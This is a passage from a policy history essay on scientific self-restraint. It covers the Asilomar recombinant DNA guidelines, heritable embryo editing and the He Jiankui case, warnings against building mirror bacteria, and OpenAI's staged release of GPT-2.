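On the last evening, Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for a chance to speak, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed anyone. Lawyers also warned Watson that an accident could close Cold Spring Harbor, which he directed. A speaker from outside science later wrote, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that his job had been to make the scientists aware of how severely society would punish them if a "Frankenstein bug" escaped. According to several accounts that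 Grace collected, the session frightened the audience and made it more willing to agree on something.

The organisers drafted a statement overnight. They expected no consensus and planned to present it as their own, without a vote, but the participants insisted on voting. A large majority supported the statement. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against it.

Participants may have agreed less than the vote suggests. Cohen later complained of an "almost religious fervor" and said that scientists with contrary views were afraid to speak. Boyer called the meeting a nightmare. The organisers also edited the text after the vote, and some participants disliked the changes. Still, three eminent scientists voted no, so open dissent was possible, at least for people of their standing.

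### Two kinds of protection

The final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), ended the general pause. It allowed most of the work to go ahead if the protection matched the estimated risk. The first kind of protection was physical and came in four levels.

| Level | Type of experiment | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
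| Minimal | Well-understood and very slight hazards | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make an organism more harmful | Entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
| Moderate | Combinations with a significant potential to cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, weakened bacteria |
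| High | Combinations that could do severe harm | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The second kind was biological. Scientists would breed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and use carriers that could multiply only in those bacteria. The idea of weakened bacteria made agreement much easier, because it offered a way to do the research with less danger. Participants also promised to share improved strains freely, so that no laboratory would have to choose between safety and speed because a rival had the better strain.

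The two kinds of protection multiply each other's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weakened engineered bacterium has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping in a given year and a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving outside. If these chances are independent, the chance that it escapes and survives is 1 in a million. A laboratory with safer bacteria could therefore manage with less elaborate rooms, and Berg and colleagues allowed for this. But the calculation depends on knowing how weak the bacteria are, and Grace found that the first disabled strains were hardier than scientists had believed. If the true chance of survival were 1 in 100, the combined risk would be a hundred times higher.

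Some experiments remained off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of any engineered culture that could make a harmful product. The organisers called all these categories provisional and expected to revise them "upward or downward" with experience.

### From a promise to a condition of funding

The NIH's new advisory committee met on the day Asilomar ended and adopted the draft statement as interim rules. Full guidelines followed in June 1976. The NIH funded most of the research and required grant recipients to follow the guidelines, so a laboratory that broke them now risked its grants as well as its reputation. This made the limit much more durable than the original appeal, but it also moved the final decision to a government agency.

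Some people wanted stricter control. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The council imposed a temporary moratorium, lifted it early in 1977, and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills over a few years, but none became law, partly because Congress was divided, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Cook-Deegan adds that scientists lobbied hard against legislation and that the first successes in gene cloning drew attention to the benefits.

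An early scandal might have destroyed public confidence in the guidelines, and one nearly occurred. In early 1977 several groups, including one at UCSF and one at Harvard, were racing to clone the insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, a UCSF researcher, heard by telephone that the NIH committee had approved a new and better carrier, and he started using it. The approval was provisional, and the rules also required the NIH director to certify the carrier. By Cook-Deegan's account, Ullrich misunderstood this at first, but learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the carrier was not certified. On 2 March he confirmed that he had cloned the rat insulin gene.

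Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department head had discussed the matter with the NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with a certified carrier. The university announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach. *Science* revealed it on 30 September, and Senate hearings followed. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly under the rules, since Harvard researchers were taking much longer on similar experiments.

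The breach posed no real danger. The forbidden carrier was safer than its replacement, and the NIH certified the forbidden one in July. But the researchers were competing hour by hour while the committee met four times a year, which gave them a strong reason to act on a rumour. Self-regulation survived partly because legislators did not yet know about the breach. Cook-Deegan thinks that if the news had come out that spring, when Congress was considering its bills, it might have led to a stricter and less flexible law.

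### Learning or erosion?

The NIH began loosening the rules in 1978, slowly at first because the 1976 guidelines gave no clear procedure for revising them. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped organise Asilomar, worried that the NIH's advisory committee was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulator. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the rules were then relaxed rapidly in the early 1980s. By about 1982 the committee had largely finished its original task and left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

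There is a strong case for calling this learning. Laboratories had created huge numbers of engineered organisms without serious harm. Scientists had found that bacteria in nature take up foreign DNA all the time, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed, and tests showed that certain carriers and weakened strains were safer than feared. Other industrialised countries relaxed their rules at about the same time. The Asilomar statement had already said that the rules should change with the evidence. Walters estimates that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most, a modest delay for protection against a danger nobody could measure in 1975.

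Fredrickson saw, though, that the original restrictions limited experiments so severely that they made it harder to find out how dangerous the experiments were. Any pause intended to gain time to gather evidence has this problem unless someone does the safety research in the meantime.

The argument that the rules eroded is that the people who judged the evidence wanted them relaxed. Some of the Asilomar organisers supported proposals in 1980 and 1981 to turn the remaining rules into a voluntary code. There was also commercial pressure to relax them. Boyer had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their collaborators produced human insulin in bacteria. Berg told Grace that people lost interest in banning the research because of the prospect of commercial products.

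Companies were among those who followed the guidelines most closely, although the guidelines did not bind privately funded work and many people had expected firms to ignore them. Genentech and the drug company Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals to the NIH committee. David Baltimore, another Asilomar organiser, told Grace that everyone in the industry followed every recommendation. Grace attributes this to social pressure and the companies' larger safety budgets. Firms also had something to gain. Fredrickson believed that the committee's reviews helped prevent delays in moving from the laboratory to the factory.

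On balance, learning explains the loosening better. Good evidence came before most of it, and decades of experience have since confirmed that evidence. But this was an easy test, because the evidence and the financial incentives both favored loosening. Grace is not convinced that the scientists would have stopped a large part of their research if it had looked moderately dangerous but there was no strong proof.

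Their precautions might not have been enough either. Grace gives an example in which organisms escape about once a month and safety measures halve the chance of an outbreak. The measures would halve the problem if the organisms caused a brief stomach upset, but if the first outbreak would destroy civilisation, they would only delay it by about a month.

### What the scientists left out

Most criticism of Asilomar concerns who made the decisions and what they agreed to discuss. Scientists were judging the danger of their own work, and several admitted that this distorted their views. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack, who had started the argument, said he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own research had been at stake.

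Baltimore announced at the opening session that the meeting would not discuss weapons or the genetic engineering of people. Berg later explained that participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and that debating every ethical question would have distracted them from the immediate one. The narrow agenda was a reasonable way to reach agreement in a few days, and both men thought it was essential to the meeting's success. One working group nevertheless recommended a treaty against military uses.

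The omission looks worse now. Cobb reports that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret weapons programme. The historian Susan Wright, in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, argues that the exclusions were deliberate. In her view, the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision to let the NIH develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to keep out questions about military, industrial and medical uses.

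The scientists also said little about money. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and UCSF had secretly applied for a patent on a key recombinant DNA technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out at the time, the scientists' attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich. The patent application was a conflict of interest that the public had good reason to know about, but it doesn't show that the scientists' fears were insincere, and Berg had given up his own experiment years earlier.

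### Fifty years later

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. *Fifty years after 'Asilomar,' scientists meet again to debate biotech's modern-day threats* (Cohen, 2025) describes how some of them began with a mock burial of the original meeting on the beach. The new agenda included biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, and "mirror life", a still-hypothetical kind of organism that some scientists already wanted to ban. With so many subjects, the participants did not try to reach one joint agreement. They published 27 statements, each of which needed the support of only a tenth of the participants.

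People who looked back on the 1975 meeting disagreed about its value. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, told WBHM for *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that although concern about danger had prompted the meeting, most participants were excited about doing the work. Hurlbut argued in *Science*, in a passage reproduced in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility*, that scientific self-regulation may protect researchers' freedom in the short run but has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust". Walters thought nearly the opposite in 2000, arguing that scientists who raised the alarm before any harm had occurred made the public more confident that they would be honest in future.

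The most detailed of the 27 statements concerned AI in biotechnology. It said that AI could help solve important problems, and outlined ways to assess its risks and prevent misuse. Cobb was more pessimistic. He argued that a technology should be debated before it is commercialized, and that it is already too late to do much to restrict the development of AI.

Grace's comparison, made ten years earlier, gives other reasons to expect the AI case to be harder. The biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do, and many of their field's most respected scientists led the effort, whereas in 2015 few AI researchers led work on AI risk. Cobb is probably right that the biologists benefited from acting before there was an industry to object. But Genentech and Eli Lilly later followed rules that did not bind them, so commercial interest does not always stop companies from accepting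 restrictions, at least when compliance is cheap and the alternative may be a stricter law.

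## Edited embryos and mirror bacteria

Forty years after Asilomar, two of its organisers, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, helped write another appeal to biologists, this time about changing the genes of human embryos. A skilled laboratory could already attempt this, and within four years a scientist in China had ignored the appeal. In 2024 a different group of biologists warned their colleagues not to build mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make.

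### Conditions instead of a ban

Most gene therapy changes cells in one patient's body, such as blood or liver cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Heritable genome editing alters sperm, eggs or embryos before a pregnancy begins, so the change reaches every cell of the child and can pass to later generations. It became much more practical after 2012, when Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at Berkeley showed how to turn CRISPR, part of a bacterial defense against viruses, into a versatile tool for editing genes.

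Doudna, Berg and Baltimore discussed the new tool with lawyers, ethicists and other scientists in Napa, California, in January 2015. Two months later, in *A Prudent Path Forward*, Baltimore, Berg, Botchan and colleagues (2015) pointed out that any researcher who knew molecular biology could now modify genomes, and that other scientists had already made heritable changes in mice and monkeys. They wanted to "strongly discourage" attempts to do the same in human patients, even in countries whose laws might allow it, while scientists and governments discussed the implications. They supported laboratory research on the technique and asked for a larger international meeting.

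Some of the 18 authors disclosed financial interests in gene editing. Doudna and the Harvard geneticist George Church, for example, had co-founded Editas Medicine, a company developing treatments. A limit on editing embryos cost such companies little, because they could still treat patients without making changes that the patients' children would inherit. Other scientists took a stricter position in *Nature* that month, writing that heritable changes "pose serious risks, and the therapeutic benefits are tenuous". The Center for Genetics and Society's *A Tipping Point on Human Germline Modification?* quotes them and describes the appeal by Doudna's group as more permissive.

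The international meeting took place in Washington that December, with the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China as hosts. Baltimore chaired its organising committee of 12, which included Berg, Doudna and two Chinese scientists. Their statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), declared that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with heritable editing in patients "unless and until" two conditions were met:

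- scientists had resolved the relevant questions of safety and effectiveness
- there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

The committee also required regulatory oversight. It judged that no proposed use met these criteria yet, and recommended revisiting the question regularly. According to Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*, Baltimore made clear that the committee had declined to use the words "ban" or "moratorium".

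Unlike the biologists of 1974, the 2015 committee set no date for a decision. It also didn't say who would decide whether society had reached a consensus, or which societies counted. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies went a little further, concluding that clinical trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria. It admitted that these criteria were "necessarily vague", and left enforcement to each country and to voluntary self-regulation.

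### How He Jiankui read the conditions

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen who had trained at Rice and Stanford universities and founded a DNA-sequencing company. In January 2017 he spoke at a small meeting in California that Doudna had organised with William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist. Science's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (2019) recounts that he concluded that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior".

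Five weeks later he asked a Shenzhen hospital for ethical approval to do it. In his application, he compared the project with the invention of IVF, which had won a Nobel Prize. He also assured the reviewers that the US National Academies had supported such work a month earlier, according to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?*. After the births, he told an international summit that he had followed the academies' guidelines. *For Rules on Creating 'CRISPR babies' from Edited Embryos* (Begley, 2019) sums up those guidelines as advice to proceed with extreme caution if society agreed. Society had not agreed, and he had said himself in January that the technique wasn't safe.

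The medical case was also weak. He Jiankui recruited eight couples in which the husband had HIV and edited their embryos to try to make the children resistant to the virus. But the fathers' infections were under control, and a standard fertility procedure already prevented them from infecting their children. The twins, whom he called Lulu and Nana, would face a risk of unintended genetic changes for protection they could get in other ways.

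He did not work alone or in complete secrecy. Ryan Ferrell, his public relations adviser, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening before the news broke. They included some who had written the academies' 2017 report. Several people who knew had objected, but only in private.

| Person | Connection with He Jiankui | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, Stanford | Former supervisor | Discouraged the plan, then urged him to get proper approval; sent congratulations on the pregnancy |
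| Craig Mello, Nobel laureate | Adviser to his company | Wrote that the experiment risked the child's health and met no real medical need; asked not to be kept informed |
| William Hurlbut, Stanford | Bioethicist he confided in | Tried to dissuade him |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford | Gene-editing researcher he confided in | Berated him |
| Steve Lombardi, consultant | Helped him find investors | Told him to deal with the ethics; approached investors about a related company |

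GEN's *CRISPR's China Crisis* reports that Porteus later wished he had alerted others. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, thought that people who knew had an ethical responsibility to speak up, though not a legal one. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene edited babies experiment* (2018), it is unclear whether speaking up would have stopped He Jiankui. Hurlbut said that people hadn't known what to do. The 2015 committee had asked for an international forum to discuss gene editing, not an office where a worried scientist could report a colleague.

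Dozens of people found out about the experiment, some of them more than a year in advance, and it still went ahead. That failure is more troubling than one scientist's disobedience, because other scientists can weaken the unilateralist's curse if they learn of a plan in time and are willing to intervene.

Would a plain ban have made a difference? The Center for Genetics and Society's *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the 'CRISPR babies' experiment?* points to He Jiankui's use of the 2017 report, and to a British report of July 2018 which concluded that heritable editing could be permissible in some circumstances. The British report could not have affected the decision to start, because a woman in the trial was pregnant by that April.

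Stricter advice from foreign academies also seems unlikely to have stopped him. The Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences' *Gene-edited babies* (2018) lists four sets of Chinese rules that he violated, two of them from 2003. Chinese investigators said he had forged documents and evaded supervision, but published no proof. *Science*, more cautiously, described some of the relevant regulations around the world as loosely worded and said they "arguably" prohibited the work in China.

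A ban might have had more effect on the people around him. Quake could advise a former student to obtain ethical approval because approval was possible under the published guidance. If the guidance had ruled the procedure out, it would have been harder for Quake to reply with congratulations to an email announcing a pregnancy.

### Punishment and a disputed moratorium

The news broke in late November 2018, just before a second international summit in Hong Kong. After He Jiankui spoke there, Baltimore, the summit's chair, told him that the scientific community had failed to regulate itself "because of a lack of transparency". The organisers condemned the experiment in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), but also thought it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials.

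He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of his company. A Chinese court convicted him of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. Lei and Qiu (2020), in *Chinese Bioethicists*, complained that the court had not explained its reasoning and that the reported wording could be interpreted in different ways. China then tightened its rules. The Hastings Center describes measures from 2023 that require ethics review at all research institutes and penalise anyone who uses one hospital's approval for work at another, as He Jiankui had done.

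Some scientists also wanted a clearer limit. In March 2019 Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on the clinical use of heritable editing. The signatories included three other members of the 2015 summit committee, one of them the geneticist Eric Lander. They proposed that no country allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it first gave public notice and discussed the matter openly.

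Doudna and Baltimore did not sign. Baltimore had avoided the word "moratorium" because it suggested firm rules, and he expected the right answer to change as the science did. Doudna wanted enforceable regulation, and argued later that year that a moratorium was no longer strong enough. Her objection has some force, since a voluntary appeal had already failed to stop He Jiankui. But a moratorium and regulation were compatible, because a fixed pause could have given governments a deadline for writing the regulations.

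One defection can encourage others, and in 2019 it seemed that this might happen. The National Academies' *One Year After Hong Kong Summit* reports that the Russian researcher Denis Rebrikov was editing a gene linked to deafness and hoped for permission to start a pregnancy. The Russian health ministry called clinical use "premature". According to USC's *Build-A-Baby*, He Jiankui's experiment remains the only one publicly known to have led to births. His treatment by the court and by other scientists probably helped deter researchers who hoped such work would win them a Nobel Prize.

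### Embryo editing becomes a business

The limit has since come under commercial pressure. In 2025 three American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, were planning or considering embryo editing (Undark, *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026). Manhattan Genomics was the first to announce its plans, under the name Manhattan Project. Its co-founder Cathy Tie told NPR that the company wanted to work "in the light, with transparency" (*The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot*).

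The company closed in March 2026. Tie blamed "co-founder conflict" in a post on X, while the press release for her next company, Origin Genomics, referred to a "constructive conclusion". Origin Genomics promised to work only in the United States, under independent ethical review, on correcting genes for severe inherited diseases. In September, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that the new company hoped to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

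According to Business Standard (2025), Preventive says it will publish all its findings and avoid clinical trials until the technology is safe. Its co-founder, Lucas Harrington, is a former student of Doudna, who has urged restraint. Preventive has also considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser. There, the company might have a large say in deciding whether the technology was safe, which is much the same problem as in 2015.

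The medical market for editing embryos looks very small. Parents who carry a faulty gene can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing adds to this mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease, and Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders that estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. Some other countries have more such couples, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands because of sickle cell disease. A company that needs many customers will be tempted to look beyond disease. Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a conference in Berkeley in June 2025 that there was little benefit in preventing disease this way, and showed a slide describing heritable modification as "Only for Enhancement". Bootstrap Bio asks on its website why only smart people should have access to "smart genes".

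Scientists still can't confirm that an edited embryo is healthy, because the editing tool may change some cells and miss others, and a test can safely sample only a few. But accuracy has improved, and Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who helped organise all three international summits on the subject, told Undark that the technology was "definitely getting there". In June 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) described new research on single-cell human embryos and other scientists' alarm about where it might lead.

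In May 2025, before most of the start-ups had announced anything, three societies representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Their members develop treatments that patients' children do not inherit, so they have a commercial reason to want the public to distinguish the two kinds of editing. They also estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade". On that estimate, the moratorium would end before anyone knew enough to lift it safely, and would presumably need to be extended.

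At least one inventor's institution can do more than appeal for restraint. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses two of the newer and more precise editing techniques, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for heritable human editing. A company that ignored this would risk a lawsuit. The restriction does not cover internal research at universities and government agencies, which need no written licence for it.

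The main barrier in the United States is a provision of roughly 100 words that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills for about a decade. It bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos, and nobody can legally start such a pregnancy without the agency's permission. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University and is William Hurlbut's son, told Undark that the provision had "held a line" and bought time for public debate. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise it. If Congress did not renew it one year, the agency could consider a company's application, and scientists' appeals would again matter a great deal.

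Other countries have moved in different directions. Japan's parliament passed a law in July 2026 to prevent the birth of gene-edited "designer babies", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines but withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes the national consultation that began in October 2026.

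Ethicists are still debating the issue too. Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international standards before clinical use begins (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026). Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new ways of reversing an edit weaken the case for prohibition (*Reversible Germline Editing Framework*, 2026). Reversal would address one of the 2015 committee's worries, that changes would be hard to remove once they had entered the population, but it would do less for a child whom the edit had already harmed.

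### A warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth generally uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or fight off a mirror bacterium. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, summarises a 300-page technical report which warns that such organisms could spread around the world, kill people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. If so, an ordinary laboratory accident could cause permanent harm worldwide.

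The report accompanied a paper in *Science* in December 2024. That paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It asked funders to make clear that they would not pay for attempts. Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and specialists in immunology, ecology, plant disease and synthetic biology, and so had much of the expertise that critics had found missing at Asilomar.

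Some of them were giving up their own goal. Two of the group wrote in Think Global Health that members had spent years working towards the technology. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had tried to create mirror cells. She told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that the remaining steps needed no scientific miracle: "I can draw you a list of things that need to happen". By the test of what people give up when they set a limit, this is strong evidence of sincere concern.

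The authors thought that someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years. Jack Szostak, another author and a Nobel laureate, considered it "probably quite some ways off", and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years. Such estimates can be badly wrong because, as Szostak added, nobody knew how many of the steps would turn out to be hard.

The researchers wanted others to challenge their findings. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* lists meetings planned for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to examine the evidence and discuss prevention. In June 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

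*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute as saying that "pretty much everyone" thought creating a mirror organism was a very bad idea. But Ireland also found that preventing it was harder than this agreement suggests. Individual mirror molecules are not alive, and they may lead to better medicines or help explain how life works, but research on them could also bring a mirror cell closer. Restricting only the last step is easy to accept but leaves little time to react, while restricting earlier steps would sacrifice useful research to prevent a danger that may be decades away.

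Another objection is that the danger remains uncertain. McCarty and Moorhouse concede this but think it is best not to find out. Biologists could loosen the rules on recombinant DNA as they gained experience, because most of the experiments were survivable if the experts had misjudged them. But building a mirror bacterium to see whether it spreads would be the mistake the warning is meant to prevent. Scientists can still study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. Unless the results are clearly reassuring, the restriction has no obvious end point.

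### Acting before anyone can do it

The two warnings came at very different stages of development. In 2015 the tool for editing embryos was cheap and widely available, and it took only one laboratory and a cooperative hospital to produce the first known births less than four years later. In 2024 no laboratory could make a mirror bacterium, and making one would still take substantial money and effort. Funders therefore have a chance to stop a project long before it succeeds, and the few people with the relevant skills can watch for colleagues who seem to be trying.

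The incentives also differ. Some parents badly want a healthy child who is genetically their own, and companies hope to sell them embryo editing. Mirror bacteria have no such market, and whoever made one would face the same danger as everyone else, so going ahead alone brings little reward in terms of the earlier payoff table. The remaining worry is that someone might make one because they doubt the danger or want to cause it.

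When a technology is new, people can still shape it easily but know too little to choose good rules. By the time they understand it, it may be too widely used to change. The medical ethicist Boy Vijlbrief described this problem to Undark as the Collingridge dilemma. Biologists working on mirror life chose to act early with limited knowledge rather than risk acting too late. That was reasonable, because waiting for better evidence could be disastrous and holding back means giving up little beyond the organism itself.

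Nobody has yet been able to break the limit on mirror bacteria, so the lack of violations since 2024 is not a success comparable to biologists' compliance with the 1974 moratorium. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) still described mirror organisms as hypothetical, but reported a possible way to detect them. A reliable detector could reveal that someone had released a mirror organism, though it might then be too late to contain it.

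## Delayed release of language models: GPT-2 and LLaMA

Unlike the biologists who warned against mirror bacteria before anyone could make them, OpenAI had already built the technology it restricted. In February 2019 it decided not to publish the full version of its language model GPT-2, and for almost nine months it shared that version with only a few partners. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its model LLaMA only to researchers it had approved, but the weights leaked within about a week.

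### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue an opening passage coherently for a page or more. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. OpenAI estimated that it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones.

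AI researchers at the time usually shared their trained models. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

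OpenAI never expected the restriction to last. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted a "staged release", publishing progressively larger versions while sharing the unpublished ones with selected partners.

| Release | Parameters | Share of full size | What others could do by then |
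|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% | Many could train a model about as capable as this one |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100% | Others had released larger models |

The last column shows the marginal-risk argument in practice. In May, OpenAI said that other people's progress had influenced what it was willing to release. By 5 November, when Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported the final stage, larger models were already public. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

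The delay produced some evidence about misuse. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. In a later survey, readers gave the three largest versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of size. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two, 0.19, as a reason to release the full model. The increase over the smallest of the three, which was already public in May, was 0.84, so the choice of baseline mattered here too.

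Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Detecting the output was also hard. OpenAI reported in August that the accuracy of automatic detectors was in the low to mid 90s percent range, and thought it might need to be 99.9% or more. To see why, suppose 100 articles in 10,000 are machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so most of its flags will be wrong. At 99.9%, it will flag about 100 machine-written articles and about 10 human-written ones.

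By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged it could not be aware of every threat. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's longer report, also cites the model's beneficial uses and discussions with other researchers as reasons for releasing it. The lack of visible harm is fairly good evidence that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, because a version that readers found almost as convincing had been public for more than two months. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI could have known that in February.

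### Two students and one change of mind

In August 2019, just over six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, with weights that anyone could download. They reportedly used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, the students were 23 and 24 and wanted to show that this kind of work didn't require an elite laboratory. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate.

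Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had earlier built a model the same size as GPT-2 on Google's specialised chips, but made a different choice about releasing it. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he complains about obscure error messages and Google's documentation, which he calls "a god damn Kafkaesque nightmare". A patient person could overcome these obstacles, so they offered OpenAI little lasting protection.

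Leahy announced in June 2019 that he would release his model, then decided against it after talking to OpenAI staff and others. They persuaded him that somebody would eventually build a seriously threatening model and that developers needed a habit of holding back before then, though he did not conclude that GPT-2 itself was such a threat. His decision was close to the principle of conformity that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, because he deferred to other people's judgment where his own differed. The public lost little by his restraint, since tests suggested that his model was much weaker than OpenAI's. He did not treat withholding as a general rule, and in 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a group that went on to publish the weights of larger language models.

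One developer's restraint could not protect the secret when several other groups had the same ability, and falling costs would have ended the secrecy anyway. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model that matched GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. It took about three hours of computing and cost roughly $73. Karpathy put the original training cost at about $43,000, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. At the same rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million five years later, though nobody knows whether the rate holds for much larger models.

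### Publicity or practice

Many academics disliked OpenAI's decision from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among language researchers, who argued that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. Packt Hub collected similar comments. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear, thwarting reproducibility, and ignoring other groups' work on the same problem. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, which had good work to show, an inflated reputation for it, and a chance to talk about saving the world.

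The complaint about reproducibility is the stronger of the two. Other scientists could not check OpenAI's results on the full model, or study its biases and weaknesses, unless OpenAI chose them as partners. Withholding the model also made it harder to build detectors for the text it generated, and OpenAI gave improving detection as a reason for the final release.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the delayed release of GPT-2 to MIT Technology Review as practice for handling models that might be more dangerous. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had doubts about the publicity, although researchers at his institute had adopted a similar staged release for their model Grover. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* went further, arguing that withholding the model was justified on its merits because fake media had never been so easy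 to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

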